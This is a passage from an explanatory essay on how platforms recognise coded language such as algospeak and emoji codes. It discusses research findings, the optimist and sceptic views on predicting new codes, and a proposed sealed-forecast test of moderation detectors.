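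User reports are slower but more specific, because the person who reports a post can say what it means. They work best for posts that reach outsiders. The carrot emoji stayed in use for over a year in groups whose members had no wish to report one another.

Recognising coded language can also depend on the reader's expertise. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) studied 13,780 Reddit posts about climate change that scored highly for evasive language, out of about 721,000. They found that people could notice a mild label standing in for a harsher one whatever their expertise, but only readers who knew the science recognised misused scientific jargon. Where expert readers could recognise the misuse, the estimated harm was 16.5% lower. Agarwal and Falade conclude that platforms should teach users in general about euphemisms but send misused jargon to experts in the subject.

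This is a good reason to ask a forum's own moderators about a suspicious term before asking a general reviewer. The 16.5% figure is less certain because a language model estimated the harm, although its ratings agreed substantially with experts'. The researchers also started with posts that already scored highly for evasion, so the study doesn't show how often a community notices a code that such scoring misses.

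### Where optimists and sceptics differ

Optimists and sceptics can both accept that no tester would have predicted the carrot and that people will go on respelling words. They disagree about how much forbidden content depends on arbitrary codes and how much a platform gains by recognising such codes quickly.

In the TikTok and Bluesky sample, only about 14% of the coded posts gave an ordinary word or sign a new meaning, while 37% used sound-alikes. If those proportions hold generally, they seem to support the optimist's view that testers can generate most codes in advance. But the annotators could mark only the codes they recognised, and they were most likely to miss well-chosen ordinary words. The sample also counts lawful and harmful codes together, and a sceptic could reasonably expect drug dealers to use more arbitrary codes than people who write "seggs" for "sex".

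The value of recognizing a code quickly depends on how users respond to a block. Suppose a platform blocks each new code after seven days. If users would otherwise have kept the code for 60 days, the block prevents 88% of its use. If they switch to another code on the day of the block, and the platform again needs seven days to block it, an unblocked code is always in circulation. The platform then gains only from the readers lost at each switch.

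That loss could be large for algospeak, which needs a wide audience, but a closed group can send all its members a new code in one message and lose almost nobody. Optimists could therefore be right about algospeak and sceptics right about closed groups.

### A test with frozen predictions

Testing predictions made in advance could settle much of this. On a fixed date, a red team would seal a forecast of how often users will apply each operation, a ranked list of 100 substitutes for each forbidden subject, and a copy of its detection system, and would leave all three unchanged afterwards. The platform would not act on the list during the test, because blocking the predicted words would change which words users chose.

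Over the next six months, people outside the red team would collect new codes from user reports, community moderators and random samples of posts. They must not use the sealed detector to find codes, because that would add codes it catches but not codes it misses, inflating its measured detection rate. They would also search older posts and discard any code that was in use before the fixed date.

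The team should compare each forecast with a simple baseline. A forecast that "some users will respell words" is certain to come true, so the team should forecast proportions and compare its errors with those of a forecast that repeats last year's figures. The ranked list should contain more of the new codes than 100 common nouns chosen at random, and its score should include the number of ordinary posts that contain the listed words. The team should measure early recognition by the number of days from a code's first use to the detector's first alert, and by the number of false alarms that analysts had to read. The baseline for early recognition is the date of the first user report.

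The team could also train two copies of the classifier, one with the variants it predicted and one without, and compare their recall on posts that use the new codes. This would show whether predicting variants improves moderation, which matters more than whether the predictions were right.

Six months on one platform might not yield enough new codes to estimate the hit rate precisely. If the collectors find 40 new codes and the sealed list contains 8 of them, its hit rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 36%. Several platforms would probably have to run the test together.

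Nobody seems to have published such a test for coded language by early December 2026. The slang experiment by Sun and colleagues is the closest, since it used only past data to predict the following decade. But they ran it in hindsight, on slang that had lasted long enough to enter a dictionary. Sasse and colleagues hid known terms instead of waiting for new ones, much as Lal and colleagues hid known types of harm. Firoozfar and colleagues write that their taxonomy still needs testing on samples from different periods.

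Researchers could get an answer without waiting six months by taking a language model whose training data ended on a known date and testing it only on codes that first appeared later. They would still need a platform's archive to establish when each code first appeared.
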